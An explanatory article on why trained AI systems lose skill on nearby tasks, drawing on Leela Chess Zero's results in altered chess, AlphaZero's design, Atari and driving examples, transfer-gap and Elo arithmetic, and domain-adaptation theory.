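# Why skilled AI systems fail on nearby tasks: evidence from chess, Go, driving and image generation

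## What it means for a skill to carry over

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that learned by playing millions of games against itself from the normal starting position. When queens replaced the rooks in that position, it lost all six of its games against three other chess programs, according to the project's blog post *CCCC Leela-Komodo event for 3rd place and Chess variants tournament!* (2018).

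Machine learning systems learn skills from practice or from examples, and people often want to use those skills in slightly different situations, such as under a new rule, in another car, or for a picture of something else. Sometimes most of the skill fails to carry over. Researchers study this problem under the names of generalisation and transfer. Much of their vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to a score. They want to know how far a learned skill depends on the particular data that produced it, and counting failures is not enough to find out.

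### Inside and outside the training distribution

A system's training distribution is the range of situations that came up in its training and how often each one did. Frequency matters as much as range, because a program will have learned next to nothing from a kind of position that came up twice in forty million games, even though it is technically inside the range. An input that training never or almost never produced is out-of-distribution. The task a system was trained for is the source task, and the nearby task someone then tries it on is the target task.

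Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tests on new situations from the same distribution from tests on a different distribution. Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels, is a test of the first kind. A program trains on 200 levels of a game and is then tested on the full range of levels. A program that had only memorised its 200 levels would fail, so passing shows that it learned something that applies to other levels. But the new levels come from the same generator as the training levels. A robot that trains in a simulator and then works in a real building faces a different distribution, and success on new Procgen levels is weak evidence of how well a system will handle that kind of change.

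Suppose driving software trains on cars weighing between 1,000 and 2,000 kilograms. Driving a 1,500-kilogram car requires interpolation (performing within the range of training conditions), while driving a 3,000-kilogram van requires extrapolation (performing outside it). Now suppose every light car in training had a short wheelbase (the distance between the axles) and every heavy car had a long one. Driving a heavy car with a short wheelbase requires what Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation, because both values appeared in training but never together. Nothing in the training data showed that weight and wheelbase can vary independently.

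Zero-shot transfer means using a trained system on the target task without further training. Kirk and colleagues use the term strictly, allowing no practice on the target task and no data from it, though a program with memory may still adjust during a single attempt. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network on a smaller, more specific set of data. If a system does badly zero-shot but recovers after a little fine-tuning, it had probably already learned a good deal that was useful for the target task. Zero-shot performance still matters most for a self-driving car, which has to handle unfamiliar traffic without being retrained first.

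Some failures to transfer are weak evidence about the learner. Kirk and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct pairs of tasks where nothing in the first could prepare any system for the second. For example, if the goal changes and the program gets no signal of the change, it will keep pursuing the old goal and has no way to do better. Kirk and colleagues conclude that "generalises well" is underspecified until someone states what changed.

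### The network and the search

Many strong game programs follow the design of AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, developed at the AI company DeepMind. It combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position *s* and produces two outputs:

(**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*)

Here **p** gives a probability to each possible move, and *v* estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). The network computes both before any search through future moves.

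The search then looks ahead by running many short simulations from the current position. In each one, it favors moves that the network rates as likely, that have scored well so far, or that it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses that value to update the running averages for the moves that led there. In a match, the program plays the move it tried most often in the simulations.

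Programmers give the search the exact rules of the game. If someone changes the rules, a search given the new ones will immediately play only legal moves, but the network's evaluations will still reflect the old game. Looking ahead can correct some bad evaluations, because the search will eventually reach the point where a bad line loses the queen. How much it can correct depends on how far ahead the program can look. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional engine that at the time evaluated positions using features people had written and tuned. AlphaZero made up the difference by using its network to select the few lines worth examining, so an error in the network harms its play more.

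The network's training data come from self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. AlphaZero began with random settings and played itself, using the search for both sides. For each position it kept the search's distribution of visits over moves, **π**, and the eventual result of the game, *z*. Training then adjusted the network's parameters θ to reduce

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

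The first term pulls the predicted result towards the real one, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those produced by the search. The last term keeps the parameters small. The improved network guides the next games, which yield better training targets, and the cycle repeats. In effect, the network learns to estimate in a single evaluation what the search needed 800 simulations to work out. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games.

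Even 44 million games cover a tiny fraction of possible chess positions, so the network cannot play just by remembering them. As Pieter Abbeel, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), "you need to generalize, capture the essence". AlphaZero clearly generalized to some extent. Silver and colleagues started it from each of the twelve most popular human openings, and in 1,200 games against Stockfish it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24. They took this as a sign that it had mastered a wide spectrum of chess. They may be right, but the test stayed well inside AlphaZero's training distribution, because it had discovered all twelve openings and played them often during self-play.

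In self-play, the program's own choices determine which positions it trains on. Silver and colleagues added random noise to the search during training so that the games would not all follow the same few lines, but lines that the program regards as bad still tend to become rare. Self-play also needs a simulator that reproduces the task perfectly, which is available for board games but not for driving. This is one reason developers of driving software depend on recorded driving and approximate simulators.

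### One method, separate networks

AlphaZero beat or outscored the strongest available programs at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, using a separate network for each game. Silver and colleagues trained each network from random settings, so no chess skill went into the Go network. The method did carry over: all three networks had the same learning algorithm, the same general architecture and nearly all the same tuning, with an adjustment for how many legal moves each game usually offers.

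AlphaZero's Go network could not have taken a chess position directly as input, because each game has its own encoding, a fixed form in which the network receives a position. The encodings are stacks of board-sized grids called planes. One plane might mark the squares that hold the player's own knights. Go uses 17 planes of 19 by 19 points, chess 119 planes of 8 by 8, and shogi 362 planes of 9 by 9. The outputs also differ, with 4,672 possible moves in the chess format and 362 in the Go format.

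Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, followed the same practice for much smaller changes. To see what chess would be like under nine different rule changes, such as a ban on castling or a rule that stalemate wins the game, they trained AlphaZero from scratch for each. It learned to play every variant competently. This is good evidence that the method works for altered chess, but they had no reason to test the ordinary chess network on the variants, so the results don't show whether it could have played them competently.

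*Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021) reports that programs of this type were normally trained from scratch for each new game. One reason is that many game networks end in fully connected layers, where each point on the board has its own weights leading to each output, so the weights no longer fit if the board size changes. A convolutional layer applies one small filter, typically three squares by three, all over the board, so it runs on a board of any size. Soemers and colleagues used networks made up of such layers, matched the input planes that mean the same thing in two games (the first player's pieces in Hex and in Go, for example) and copied the trained weights across. They report successes both without further training (zero-shot) and with fine-tuning. When a network cannot run on a new task at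 all, the cause may therefore be the shape of the input rather than a narrow skill.

### What can change between source and target

| What changes | An example |
|---|---|
| Encoding | A chess position arrives without the moves that led to it |
| Starting state | The pieces begin on other squares |
| Rules or goal | Castling disappears, or stalemate becomes a win |
| Opponent | A player makes moves that self-play rarely produced |
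| Body | Driving software moves from a small car to a long van |
| Subject matter | A user asks an image generator for an unusual animal |

Real cases often involve more than one kind of change. Banning castling changes the rules, and it also leads to middlegames with exposed kings that are rare in ordinary chess.

A change in encoding is the most likely to mislead, because it can ruin a system's play without changing the task. AlphaZero's chess input covers the current position and the seven before it. Leela also takes recent positions as input, but its opponents in the six games it lost did not. Those games started from the board position alone, without earlier moves, which the blogger counted as a handicap on top of the unfamiliar pieces. Leela would have to be tested with that history restored before the losses could be attributed to the queens.

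Kirk and colleagues sort changes into four types: the starting state, the dynamics (how the world responds to an action), the observations and the reward. Body changes are mostly changes of dynamics, since a heavier car responds differently to the same steering and braking. Their survey doesn't cover opponents, though one could treat an opponent as part of the dynamics. Of the 55 test environments they catalogued, 42 vary the starting state, only 19 vary the dynamics, and just one varies the dynamics alone. They attribute this to convenience, since rearranging objects in a simulator is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. So research at the time covered least the kind of change that matters most when software moves to another vehicle.

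### The transfer gap

The obvious measure of failed transfer is the drop in score from source to target. Kirk and colleagues define a similar measure, the generalisation gap, as average performance on the training conditions minus average performance on the test conditions, but they also warn about it. A program that acts at random scores equally badly on both, so it gets a perfect gap of zero. The gap also includes any difference in difficulty between the training and test conditions.

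The remedy is to change the reference point. The transfer gap is how far a moved system falls short, on the target task, of a comparable system trained for that task. Write *R*(A, B) for the average score on task B of a system that trained on task A, with S for source and T for target:

transfer gap = *R*(T, T) − *R*(S, T)

raw drop = *R*(S, S) − *R*(S, T) = transfer gap + [*R*(S, S) − *R*(T, T)]

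When a system moves to a new task, the drop in its score has two parts. The transfer gap is how far it falls short of a system trained on the new task. The rest is the difference between the two systems' scores, each on its home task, and mostly reflects how hard the tasks are. Suppose driving software completes 95% of its routes on dry roads and 70% on ice, a drop of 25 points. If software trained on ice completes 73%, the transfer gap is 3 points, and the other 22 mostly reflect the difficulty of driving on ice. If the ice-trained software completes 94%, the transfer gap is 24 points, and nearly all of the drop comes from skill that didn't carry over. An easy new task can hide a gap. A system that scores 90% on both tasks shows no drop, but one trained on the new task might have scored 99%, which would make the gap 9 points.

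Research on transfer already compares learners that start with transferred knowledge against learners that start from scratch. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) compares how fast the two reach a given standard on the target task and how well they finally perform. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a transfer ratio, the final performance with transfer divided by the final performance without it. These measures mostly concern systems that keep learning on the target task. For such systems, researchers must also choose whether to count the time spent on the source task, since a fine-tuned network that beats one trained from scratch may simply have had more training in total.

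It is hard to establish that a specialist is "comparable", and one with too little training makes the moved system look good. Tomašev and colleagues had no established opponents for their new kinds of chess, so they found it hard to assess how strong each network was and asked the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik to judge the play. They thought it reasonable to assume similar strength across variants, and it probably is, but they did not measure it. In many published cases, nobody trained a specialist at all. Leela's six losses, for example, come from a comparison with general-purpose engines, and no version of Leela had been trained with three queens a side.

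### Reading Elo differences

Results in chess and Go usually come as Elo ratings, a scale on which the difference between two players predicts their score against each other. If one player's rating is higher by *d* points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. For *d* = 100 the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), about 0.562, and the expected score is 1/1.562, or 64%. For *d* = 300 it is 10^(−0.75), about 0.178, which gives 1/1.178, or 85%. The conversion table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, has the same two values.

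One participant in the forum thread *Leela is more Chess-domain specific than regular Chess engines* (2018) estimated that Leela was about 100 rating points weaker than traditional engines on a set of odd positions, and was surprised that the gap was so small. At that gap, Leela would score roughly 36 points to their 64 over a hundred games, making it clearly weaker but far from helpless.

A score of zero can't be converted to an Elo difference, because the formula gives 0% only when the difference is infinite. Short matches can therefore be misleading, since six losses out of six are compatible with a wide range of true differences. If no game could end in a draw, a player 100 points weaker would lose six in a row about 7% of the time, and a player 300 points weaker about 37% of the time.

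Elo ratings help when the target task is harder for everyone, because both players face the same strange position. If two programs are equal at ordinary chess and one is 100 points behind at altered chess, that program has lost 100 points relative to the other, however difficult the new game is. But this compares it only with that opponent, which may have lost strength too. Ratings are also valid only within the pool of players that produced them, and Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws in high-level chess compress the scale. A 100-point loss in chess and a 100-point loss in Go therefore need not be equally serious.

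## Four explanations of why a skilled system fails on a nearby task

At least four explanations could account for Leela's losses with three queens a side. It may have learned little that applies outside the positions that arise in ordinary chess. It may have been able to learn the altered game but never practiced it. The missing move history may have made it misjudge positions that it could otherwise have played well. Or the losses may need no special explanation, because any player, human or machine, gets worse when the pieces change. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, though several can apply to the same failure.

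### Skill tied to the training data

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) separates skill at a task from intelligence, which it defines as how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into new skills. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must be good at learning. A program can play well without being good at learning, because its developers can give it skill by building in knowledge or supplying more data.

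Chollet illustrates this with a program built on a lookup table. The table lists situations with the right action for each, and the program handles a new situation by copying the action from the most similar entry. Given unlimited data, it could play any video game well. Adding entries would improve its play but not its ability to generalise, which depends only on its rule for judging similarity. Chollet thought the evidence in 2019 showed that deep networks were conceptually similar to this table. He didn't rule out that later methods might generalise better, but said that a high score at one game could never show it.

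Chollet's scale of generalisation starts with programs that face nothing new, such as one that works through every possible game of tic-tac-toe. Local generalisation means handling new cases from a known distribution after seeing many examples, as when a network tells cats from dogs in photographs it has never seen. Chollet also counts success on unseen levels of a video game as local. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of tasks, including situations that the developers could not foresee, as with a robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and Chollet's only examples are humans and possibly other intelligent species.

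Chollet also proposed a test, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC that are easy for people and hard to prepare for. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle, and notes that systems beat the first version by using more computing power. Under Chollet's definition, the resources a system uses matter as well as its score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold.

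*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) makes the case with the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. DQN, a DeepMind network that learned Atari games from the pixels and the score, trained on Frostbite for about 924 hours. It reached less than 10% of the score of a professional player who had practised for two hours. Later versions reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, but one of them was still below 3.5% after two hours, close to random play. Two of the researchers matched the professional within 20 minutes of play, after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. This was an informal trial with two motivated players, but they played for far less time than DQN.

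Lake and colleagues claim that changing the colours or the goal would ruin DQN's play unless someone retrained it. They suggest new goals such as getting the lowest possible score or catching as many fish as possible. A person who knows how the game works can plan for any of these, whereas DQN has only learned which action suits which screen for one goal. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it. It also fits AlphaZero less well, because AlphaZero's search has an exact model of the rules, though its network's values were learned for the old goal.

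They then ask whether AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, could play Go on a triangular board or one with holes in it. A skilled human can adapt to such games without relearning Go. They think AlphaGo would need substantial reprogramming and retraining, even though it had played tens of millions of games, while Lee Sedol, the champion it beat, had played perhaps 50,000 in his life.

Gary Marcus makes a similar argument about AlphaGo and its successors in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He writes that they might need retraining from scratch for a board of another size or for a game in which the aim is to lose, and that there was no evidence they could transfer learning from one game to another. But DeepMind had not published a test of this, so the lack of evidence did little to show whether they could.

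The most recent statement comes from Ilya Sutskever, founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, who told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". He was talking mainly about large language models. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for only 100 hours and does nearly as well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever gave no measurement of how much worse the models generalize.

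These critics disagree about the remedy. Marcus wants developers to build in more knowledge of things like objects and causes. Chollet warns that built-in knowledge can raise a score without improving generalisation, just as extra data can. Sutskever doubts that inherited knowledge explains the human advantage, because people also learn mathematics and programming robustly, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the problem to the architecture, because current networks can combine familiar parts in new ways but nothing in their design ensures that they will.

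### Too little coverage

A reviewer of the Frostbite argument objected that the person and the network were not really doing the same task, because the person had years of experience with games and moving objects, while DQN started from nothing. By this argument, a network with comparable experience may generalise in a comparable way. On this view, a system fails on a variation because its training never included that variation, and adding it to the training fixes the failure.

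Even an excellent learner could misjudge a heavy car with a short wheelbase if every heavy car in its training had a long one. Tomašev and colleagues' chess experiments also fit this view, because AlphaZero learned every altered game once it could practise, though it started each one from scratch.

Some early results suggest that broad training helps with tasks outside the training set. Lake and colleagues describe Actor-Mimic, a program that learned 13 Atari games by imitating expert networks, with about four million frames of each game. On new games, it could then reach scores in one or two million frames that might take an untrained network four or five million. The earlier training did transfer, but it had used some 52 million frames, so it saved frames overall only if the program was then taught many more games. Lake and colleagues also describe PhysNet, a network that predicted whether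 towers of blocks would fall. After training on towers of two and three blocks, it could judge towers of four, but it took at least 100,000 training scenes to learn this single judgement.

Researchers have long disagreed about how much AI systems can learn from experience. Marcus recounts a 2017 debate in which he listed ten things that AI systems might need built in, including representations of objects, causality and a capacity to weigh costs and benefits. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, replied that none of them had to be innate. Lake and colleagues sympathise with the hope that bigger datasets and richer tasks will be enough, but doubt that it is realistic. In their view, ordinary training adjusts the weights of a fixed network, but human-like learning may require a different structure.

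Chollet would accept much of the coverage argument. Adding situations to the lookup table does fix failures on those situations, and he calls this a fair strategy for anyone who only wants skill at that task. But if a chess program practises with three queens a side and is then given three knights a side, Chollet would expect it to need practice again. Someone who trusts coverage would expect it to need less practice for each new variation as it trains on more kinds of altered chess. This disagreement matters most where nobody can list all the variations in advance, as on public roads.

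### Encoding and design

A system may also have the knowledge it needs and fail because of the fixed parts around it. Marcus supplies much of the material for this explanation, although his own aim is to show that AI needs more built-in structure. He writes cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in ways of representing things, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, as starting from a blank slate. On a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be close to zero. Marcus points out that its programmers had built in the tree search, the layout of the board and the rules. They also added a routine that exploited the symmetry of the Go board. AlphaZero's chess version omitted this routine because chess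 positions lack that symmetry. Marcus concludes that such features restrict each version to one game. Soemers and colleagues successfully moved networks between board sizes, which suggests that the restriction can come from the design and not from what the network learned.

A similar problem can arise in driving. Suppose a learned model plans a path and a separate controller turns it into steering. At low speed, a vehicle's turning radius is roughly its wheelbase divided by the tangent of the angle of its front wheels. With the wheels at 10 degrees, a car with a wheelbase of 2.5 metres has a turning radius of about 14 metres, while a van with a wheelbase of 3.7 metres has one of about 21 metres. If the system is moved from the car to the van and the controller still uses the car's wheelbase, the van will run wide on every bend. The planner may have chosen a good path, and correcting the wheelbase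 setting would fix the steering.

The natural test is to repair the input or the controller without changing the learned part. If performance recovers, the system already had the knowledge it needed. The test is less conclusive when the network has come to rely on the old format. Leela learned with move history available, so a blank history is both an encoding fault and an input that its training rarely covered. If its developers had often hidden the history during training, the network might have learned to manage without it.

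Who does the repair also matters a lot for judging what the software learned. Chollet distinguishes situations that are new to the system from situations that are new to both the system and its developer. When an engineer foresees the van and adds a setting for wheelbase, the software will work in the van, but much of the credit for generalising belongs to the engineer. This may not matter to a company that wants its vans to drive safely.

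### Limits that every learner shares

Failure on a nearby task may be a normal consequence of getting good at something, for people as well as machines, rather than a defect, as the other explanations treat it. Chollet comes closest to making a case for this, though he does not think that people and current machines are comparable. He argues that human intelligence is general only within the range of tasks that people evolved for or can relate to those tasks, and that outside this range people are highly specialised.

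His most telling example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points. People solve small maps nearly perfectly by eye. When asked for the longest route through the same points, they do worse than a very simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Only the goal has changed, much as in the Frostbite variations that Lake and colleagues thought would defeat DQN. People also pack shapes well in two dimensions, much less well in three, and hardly at all in four.

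Practice may make people more rigid too. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that a skill can become a habit with routine use, as the brain moves from planning towards stored responses. Sutskever's example of narrow skill is also a person, a student with 10,000 hours of practice. If his analogy holds, the narrowness comes at least partly from how the student trained, and a person trained like a language model would have some of the same faults.

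Chollet also cites the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method that does better than chance on some problems must therefore do worse on others, so no learner can be best at everything. But the theorem has little bearing on chess with three queens a side, because the average gives equal weight to every possible problem, including vast numbers with no useful pattern, whereas ordinary and altered chess share nearly all their rules. The theorem is consistent with a player being excellent at both.

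One bad result for people also doesn't show that they transfer skills as poorly as machines. The explanation requires people to lose about as much skill as a program does when both face the same change. Lake and colleagues, like Marcus, believe that people lose far less, but most of their examples describe what people can obviously do and don't measure how much skill they lose.

### What a guarantee of transfer requires

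Learning theory offers a more exact account of when skill must carry over. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a classifier *h* that gives yes-or-no answers, such as a spam filter trained on the email of existing users and then moved to a new user. They proved that its error rate on the target, ε_T(*h*), has an upper limit:

ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*d*(S, T) + λ

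The first term, ε_S(*h*), is its error rate on the source. The second depends on *d*, the distance between the source and target distributions. Ben-David and colleagues define ½*d* as the largest difference, for any pair of classifiers the learner could have produced, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. Researchers can estimate *d* without knowing the right answers, since it depends only on whether classifiers agree. The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint predictor, the available classifier with the lowest total error on the source and target.

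The proof compares *h* with the best joint predictor, *h*\*. On the target, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½*d* more often on the target than on the source, and on the source they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of *h* is therefore at most its source error plus ½*d* plus λ, where λ is the sum of *h*\*'s errors on the source and the target.

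A large λ means that no available classifier does well on both tasks, so good source training cannot be expected to produce good target performance. This would happen if stalemate became a win and the network had no way to know which rule applied, because the same input would have two right answers. When λ is small, the source error and the distance matter most.

The inequality sets only an upper limit on the target error, so a large distance does not mean that a system will fail. Suppose the source error is 2%, the distance term 40% and λ 3%. The target error can then be no higher than 45%, but it could also be 2%. In the extreme case, two classifiers agree on every source input and disagree on every target input. The distance term is then 100%, so the limit allows any target error. One classifier may be right about every target input and the other wrong about all of them, and no amount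 of source data could distinguish them. Which one a system learns depends on its built-in preferences, which are a large part of what the critics of deep learning are arguing about.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the related point that success cannot be guaranteed without further assumptions when source and target don't overlap. To prove that a method must fail, researchers need a lower limit on its error. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) derives a lower limit on the combined source and target error of methods that make the two look alike inside the network.

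In practice the upper limit is often too loose to use. When researchers estimate the distance from *m* unlabelled examples of each domain, they have to add another term:

4√[(2*v* log 2*m* + log(2/*δ*)) / *m*]

Here *v* measures how flexible the set of classifiers is, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the limit fails. With *v* = 1,000, *δ* = 0.05 and a million examples of each, this term alone comes to about 0.68, or 68 percentage points of possible error. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, tested existing limits of this kind on image classification. All were vacuous, meaning too high to guarantee anything, and much of the excess came from the terms for limited samples. A newer technique greatly improved the limits.

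The theorem covers single yes-or-no decisions, so it applies to chess and driving only as an analogy. In driving, for example, a small steering error changes what the driver sees next, and errors can build up. The theorem is still useful for sorting the explanations. Missing coverage increases the distance, and so does a change of encoding. A familiar position without its move history is an unfamiliar input, so the distance can grow even when the task stays the same.

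### Questions that divide the explanations

The table lists what we should expect under each explanation. Most entries are inferences from the arguments above, because their proponents seldom made predictions this specific.

| Question | Skill tied to the data | Too little coverage | Encoding and design | Limits all learners share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system lose the rules, or only its strategy? | Strategy, and any rules it learned from data | Whatever training never varied | Neither, once the input fits | Mostly strategy |
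| Does skill reach beyond the training range? | Barely | Not until training includes the new range | Yes, if input and controller fit | A short way |
| Are there gaps inside the trained task? | Yes, where examples are thin | Yes, but practice closes them | Only where the input or network leaves something out | Yes, and experts have them too |
| Does rarity predict failure? | Yes, unless something common is very similar | Yes | No | Yes, for people too |
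| Does broader training cure it? | Only for the variations added | Yes, and in time for similar new ones | Not while the fault remains | Partly |
| Do people do better? | Much better | Only through wider experience | Yes, where their senses and hands suit more tasks | Hardly, after comparable practice |

Programmers give a chess program its rules, so a fair test of whether rules carry over to an altered game would use a system that had to learn them from examples. With an ordinary engine, researchers can turn off the search and see whether the network's evaluations still make sense in the altered game.

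A test of whether a system can work outside the range of conditions it was trained on should use conditions clearly outside that range, since nearly everyone expects the system to handle conditions within it. Even then, if a driving system fails in a much heavier van, several explanations remain possible until someone retunes the controller and tests it again.

Gaps inside the trained task are harder to attribute to encoding, because the input has the same form as the training data. If a gap closes after some practice on the relevant positions, coverage was probably the problem. A gap that remains after much more practice may mean that the network cannot represent what the position requires.

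A request can be rare because it involves something rare or because it combines common things in a rare way. For example, a user might ask an image generator for an animal that hardly appears in the training data, or for two common animals in an arrangement that hardly appears there. If the system handles each part well and fails only when they come together, a shortage of examples of the parts can't explain the failure. Lake and colleagues would attribute it to a lack of reusable concepts, while someone who favors the coverage explanation would ask how many kinds of combination the system had seen.

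The cleanest way to distinguish Chollet's position from the coverage argument is to train a program on nine kinds of altered chess and test it on a tenth that it never practised. Both positions predict improvement on the nine. If the program also played the tenth better than one that had practised only ordinary chess for equally long, that would favour the coverage argument.

Comparisons with people need the same care. A grandmaster who still plays well when each side has three queens may be much weaker than at ordinary chess, and this could go unnoticed because that game has no specialists to compare the grandmaster with.

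## Chess engines on altered chess: what they keep and what they lose

A chess program playing an altered game could make illegal moves, or it could make legal but bad ones. Leela and AlphaZero have the rules built in, so their results are evidence only about strategy. In 2025 a group in Cambridge and Tübingen tested for both kinds of failure, using a network that had to learn the rules from examples.

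### Leela's altered starts in 2018

Leela Chess Zero's post on the three-queens games covered five altered starting positions, which Chess.com had chosen for a tournament between six engines. Before the tournament, the blogger ran a small trial in which Leela played two games from each position against each of Stockfish, Ethereal and Andscacs.

| Altered start | Leela's points out of 6 |
|---|---|
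| White has seven knights and a king behind its pawns, and Black has no knights | 1 |
| "Vertical Chess", in which the first moves are forced and several queens soon appear | 1 |
| White has no f-pawn | 3 |
| White's pieces start one rank further forward | 4.5 |
| Queens replace the rooks on both sides | 0 |

Leela scored 7.5 out of 12 in the games that started with a missing pawn or advanced pieces, which soon lead to positions that look like ordinary chess. It scored 2 out of 18 from the other three starting positions. In the seven-knights games, it gave up knights for pawns. In Vertical Chess, it sometimes failed to recapture a queen, and it had losing positions by the third or fourth move. In some three-queens games, it still evaluated its own side as better when it was down a queen for a bishop and close to checkmate.

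The blogger showed that a missing move history could badly hurt Leela's play, using a position in which a pawn attacks Black's queen and the queen can capture a bishop. When Leela received the two preceding half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), it chose the capture at once. When it received only the board, it left the queen where it was for about the first 250,000 positions of its search, and evaluated White as ahead by the equivalent of about 17 pawns. This is probably because blank histories occurred in training only at the start of a game, when nothing is under attack.

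All five starts had this handicap, though, and Leela still scored 4.5 from one of them. The blogger also found that one or two half-moves of history were enough to remove the handicap, so it fades soon after play begins. A bad first move or two might be enough to lose at Vertical Chess, but it is harder to see how a blank history could produce a favourable evaluation much later, in a three-queens game that Leela was plainly losing. An easy test would be to start with one knight on each side already out and have both players move it back. The blogger suggested this for the start without the f-pawn but did not try it.

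Kai Laskos, who began the forum thread *Leela is more Chess-domain specific than regular Chess engines*, used a better baseline by comparing Leela's results on altered chess with its results on ordinary chess against the same engines. He suspected a flaw in the design of Leela's network. Its filters were three squares wide, so information about a rook on c1 had to pass through several layers before the network could detect that the rook attacked a queen on c8. He therefore expected Leela to cope when no piece moves far. In his first starting position, each side had a king, four knights and six pawns, and Leela performed 100 ± 30 Elo points worse than at ordinary chess. In the second, each side had a king, two queens, three rooks and four pawns, and Leela performed 300 ± 50 points worse.

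The second result fits the theory about filters, but the first doesn't, because a knight's move covers little ground and Leela still lost 100 points. Another participant thought Leela lost points because it had never trained on such positions, which would explain both results. Laskos allowed only 0.3 seconds a move, so the search had little time to correct the network. The losses might have been smaller in slower games.

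### A network that had to learn the rules

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play chess without search. Transformers are the type of network behind large language models. This one takes a position as a line of text that lists the pieces, the side to move and the castling rights. It then gives a probability to each of 1,968 conceivable moves, and it can choose an illegal one.

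The training positions came from about 10 million games on Lichess, a free chess site. Stockfish had evaluated each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds, and the network learned to predict the move that Stockfish scored highest. Before training, Mészáros and colleagues removed about 2.5 million of the 528 million positions. In these, a player had more pieces of some type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour, which is possible only after a pawn has promoted. They could therefore be sure that the network had never seen such a position, which is rarely possible with other people's systems.

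They tested it on about a thousand positions of each kind, and used a much deeper Stockfish search to judge its moves.

| Test positions | Legal moves (%) | Stockfish's first choice (%) | Among Stockfish's top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 96.9 |
| Ordinary game positions | 100 | 56.3 | 94.2 |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6 | 67.7 | 92.9 |
| Game positions with extra pieces of one type | 97.2 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
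| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6 | 30.6 | 50.5 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 | 88.8 |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0 | 22.8 | 84.6 |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks against a lone king | 90.2 | 2.0 | 13.8 |

The network still made mostly legal moves. In the thousand puzzles of the kinds removed from its training, it made four illegal moves, all with pinned pieces (pieces that cannot move without exposing their own king to capture). It handled the other 338 positions with a pin correctly. Even with a board full of knights, nine in ten of its moves were legal. During training, it learned to play legally in ordinary positions first and in the unfamiliar ones a little later, without training on the unfamiliar ones.

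Even a small error rate adds up over a game. In full games of Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, 99.36% of the network's moves were legal, compared with 99.92% in ordinary chess. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one illegal move in 40 is about 23% in Chess960 and about 3% in ordinary chess.

The network's choice of moves is harder to judge, because a move that differs from Stockfish's may be just as good. The puzzles give the clearest comparison, since each normally has only one good move at every step. On these, the network's agreement with Stockfish fell by less than three percentage points. It found the full solution to 58.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of the unfamiliar ones, so it evidently kept its ability to find short tactics when the material changed. Agreement fell much further in game positions, from 56% to about 30%, but this probably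 overstates the loss, because a player with an extra queen may have several ways to win.

The high top-ten figures for shuffled starts mean very little, because a player has at most 20 legal first moves and both programs usually avoided pushing a pawn just one square, which leaves about 12. The moves they chose are more informative. The network advanced the d-pawn or c-pawn two squares in 695 of the 959 Chess960 positions, whereas Stockfish did so in 267. Both moves are standard openings in ordinary chess, and the network mostly played them regardless of where the pieces behind the pawns stood.

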